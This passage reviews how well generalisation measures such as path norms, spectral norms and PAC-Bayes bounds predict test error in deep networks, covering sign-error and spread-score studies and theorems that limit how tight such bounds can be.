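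A finite test set makes small differences in error unreliable, so they discarded pairs of networks whose order could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, this excludes pairs that differ by less than about 2 percentage points. They gave larger differences more weight. Width affected test error so little that only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width had enough pairs left.

All 24 measures tested, including the path norm and every PAC-Bayes measure, had a worst-case sign error of 100%, meaning that each gave the wrong order for all random seeds in at least one environment. On average, the path norm and the flatness versions of the PAC-Bayes measures still did well, and spectral measures did badly.

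Results for single settings were more varied:

- *Training set size.* Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but some products of Frobenius norms rose in small networks.
- *Depth.* Most measures failed in many environments. PACBAYES_MAG_FLATNESS did well when depth rose from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. On SVHN alone, the path norm made no errors.
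- *Learning rate.* Norm-based measures did better than the others, whereas in the 2019 study PACBAYES_ORIG had a correlation of 0.71 for this setting and the path norm only 0.05.

The path norm's best result from 2019 also replicated only in part. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, although the path norm had scored 0.93 for depth on that dataset a year earlier. Dziugaite and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in the networks. For example, most networks in the 2019 study used dropout, while theirs did not.

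Some of the failures occurred only in unusual settings. On SVHN, PACBAYES_ORIG had a sign error above 1% in ten of the environments that varied depth, all of which used very wide networks, small learning rates and only 6,250 training images. A theory of generalisation should explain those cases, but someone who never trains such networks could reasonably ignore them. Valle-Pérez and Louis similarly argue that neither the average nor the worst case is always the right criterion, because what counts as good performance depends on the application.

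### Neither study corrupted any labels

Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out random labels because they considered them an artificial way to produce different networks. Dziugaite and colleagues changed the data only by switching between CIFAR-10 and SVHN or using fewer images. A good score in either study is therefore no evidence that a measure tracks label corruption.

Some measures get opposite results on the two kinds of test. In the 2017 experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, the product of spectral norms divided by the margin was higher for random labels than for true labels at every training set size, but in the 2019 study it had a τ of −0.57. Training time also rises with label corruption, but when Jiang and colleagues varied the training settings, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a τ of −0.26.

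The sign-error method could easily cover label corruption if an environment consisted of two training settings that differ only in the share of corrupted labels. For the path-norm curves that Zhang and Louis plotted for SGD, comparing the cleanest labels with the most corrupted would give a sign error near 100% at a learning rate of 0.001 and near 0% at 0.1. The average would be about 50%, no better than guessing.

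### Spread among networks with equal test error

Zhang and Louis calculated their spread scores in 2025 for Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 (another deep image classifier with skip connections), each trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Within each of these six groups they varied the learning rate, the optimiser and the stopping rule, which gave 28 configurations, and repeated each configuration with eight random seeds. They did not corrupt the labels. The table gives median scores across the groups for networks whose test errors were within 1 percentage point of each other.

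| Measure | Spread | Typical factor | Seed-adjusted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PACBAYES_MAG_ORIG | 0.08 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| PACBAYES_MAG_FLATNESS | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| PACBAYES_ORIG | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.95 | 2.6 | 1.01 |
| PACBAYES_INIT | 0.97 | 2.6 | 1.07 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.61 |
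| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | 10^28 | 73.8 |

Two networks with the same test error typically had path norms that differed by a factor of about 3. The factor was only 1.3 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, but 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. The 2019 and 2020 studies used only Network-in-Network designs, so they tested the path norm on the type of network where it varied least at a given test error.

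The problem is even worse than the median of 4.8 indicates, because a median does not depend on the size of the largest differences. For example, switching ResNet-50 from Adam to SGD could change the path norm by a factor of several hundred.

### Why a low spread is not enough

Parameter count has a spread of zero, the best possible score, because it is the same for every network in a group. Any constant would score the same, and Zhang and Louis say that stability does not make a measure correct.

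The score also depends on how the formula is written. The product of spectral norms and a version that takes a depth-based root of it always rank networks of the same architecture identically, but their spreads are 65.5 and 0.86 respectively. PACBAYES_MAG_ORIG gets a lower spread in a similar way, because the noise level σ′ enters its formula through a logarithm. Other things being equal, halving σ′ from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles PACBAYES_MAG_FLATNESS but raises PACBAYES_MAG_ORIG by only about 19%. The low spread of PACBAYES_MAG_ORIG may therefore be weak evidence of what it measures.

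For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, PACBAYES_ORIG typically differed by a factor of 1.8 between networks with equal test error. In the most favourable corruption sweep, it rose by a factor of only 1.3 from the cleanest labels to the most corrupted. The comparison is rough because the runs differed, but the training settings again appear to affect the measure more than label corruption does.

### How the adjusted score can exceed the unadjusted one

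The seed-adjusted score is meant to isolate the effect of the training settings. Zhang and Louis take the median difference between networks with different settings and subtract the median difference between networks that differ only in random seed. They replace negative results with zero.

The adjustment raised most of the scores in the table, though one might expect it to lower them all. The unadjusted score is a median over both kinds of pair together, so the pairs with shared settings lower it. Suppose four pairs with shared settings each differ by 0.1, and five pairs with different settings differ by 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The median of all nine is 0.2. The adjusted score is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, more than four times the unadjusted score.

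Pairs with shared settings make up only about 3% of all pairs in a group, but a larger share of pairs with nearly equal test error, because repeats of one configuration tend to perform similarly.

The adjusted score is therefore not a part of the unadjusted one, so their ratio isn't the share of the spread that the settings cause. The figures for PACBAYES_ORIG do show that changing the settings moves the measure much more than changing the seed. The median difference between networks with different settings must be at least as large as the adjusted score.

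### Bounds that grow with more data

The scores do not show whether much better measures are possible. Two theoretical results limit what a bound can achieve, though neither is specific to label corruption.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list four requirements for a bound: it should be small, change correctly with width and depth, apply to the network that SGD actually produces, and increase with the share of randomly flipped labels. No bound known at the time met all four. They also require the bound to shrink as fast as the error does when the training set grows.

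Some existing bounds grow with the training set even when test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. By the rates they fitted, using ten times as many examples reduced test error by a factor of about 2.7 but increased two spectral-norm bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. One of the two was the 2017 PAC-Bayes margin bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. The bounds performed better with larger batches.

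All the labels were correct, so memorising incorrect labels cannot explain the growth. The same effect may explain part of the rise in norms that Neyshabur and colleagues saw in 2017 as they enlarged the confusion set.

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds, including the path-norm bound. Uniform convergence limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. The usual way to tighten such a bound is to shrink the class. They shrink it as far as possible, keeping only functions that gradient descent learns from some training set, all with test error of at most a small ε.

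In three example problems, they prove that even this class gives a bound of at least about 1 − ε. Every function in the class has low test error, so the gap can be that large only if some function gets almost all of a typical training set wrong. Gradient descent would have learned that function from a different training set. Its decision boundary is simple overall but has tiny irregularities, and these are enough to make a bound that must cover every function in the class useless.

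The three examples are a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with a different activation. PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in these examples. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), restates this result. But the proofs do not cover all data or training methods, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that later work recovered useful results for similar problems, though only for a substitute predictor or in a restricted setting.

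### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no such bound exists for overparameterised models if it depends only on the training set, the trained function and the class of functions it came from. When the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension, any estimate of test error based only on these inputs must sometimes be wrong by at least about 1/8, and this happens for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

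For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely images, a network can label them in any way, and it fits all 500 labels in its training set. Its test error is zero if its predictions for the other 500 images are also correct, but about 25% if the labels of those images are random. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any measure computed from them has the same value. The best single prediction of test error from that value is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 points in either case.

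Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result covers path norms, spectral norms, and PAC-Bayes flatness and sharpness measures, but acknowledge that others may disagree about which bounds it covers. By the same reasoning, the result also covers the marginal-likelihood bound, which depends only on the architecture and the training set.

Using information about the training algorithm helps only partly, because a second theorem shows that no bound can be tight on every distribution for an algorithm that learns certain rich sets of functions well. One such set is the parities, which check whether the number of 1s among chosen input bits is odd. If an algorithm learns enough of these, any estimate of its error must sometimes be wrong by at least 25 percentage points.

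Neither theorem rules out tight bounds for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, and Gastpar and colleagues suggest that future work focus there. Label-corruption experiments are of this kind, since they use a few training methods on standard image sets. These experiments also don't require a tight bound. One that is always 40 points too high would fail Gastpar and colleagues' criterion but still rise correctly with every increase in corruption.
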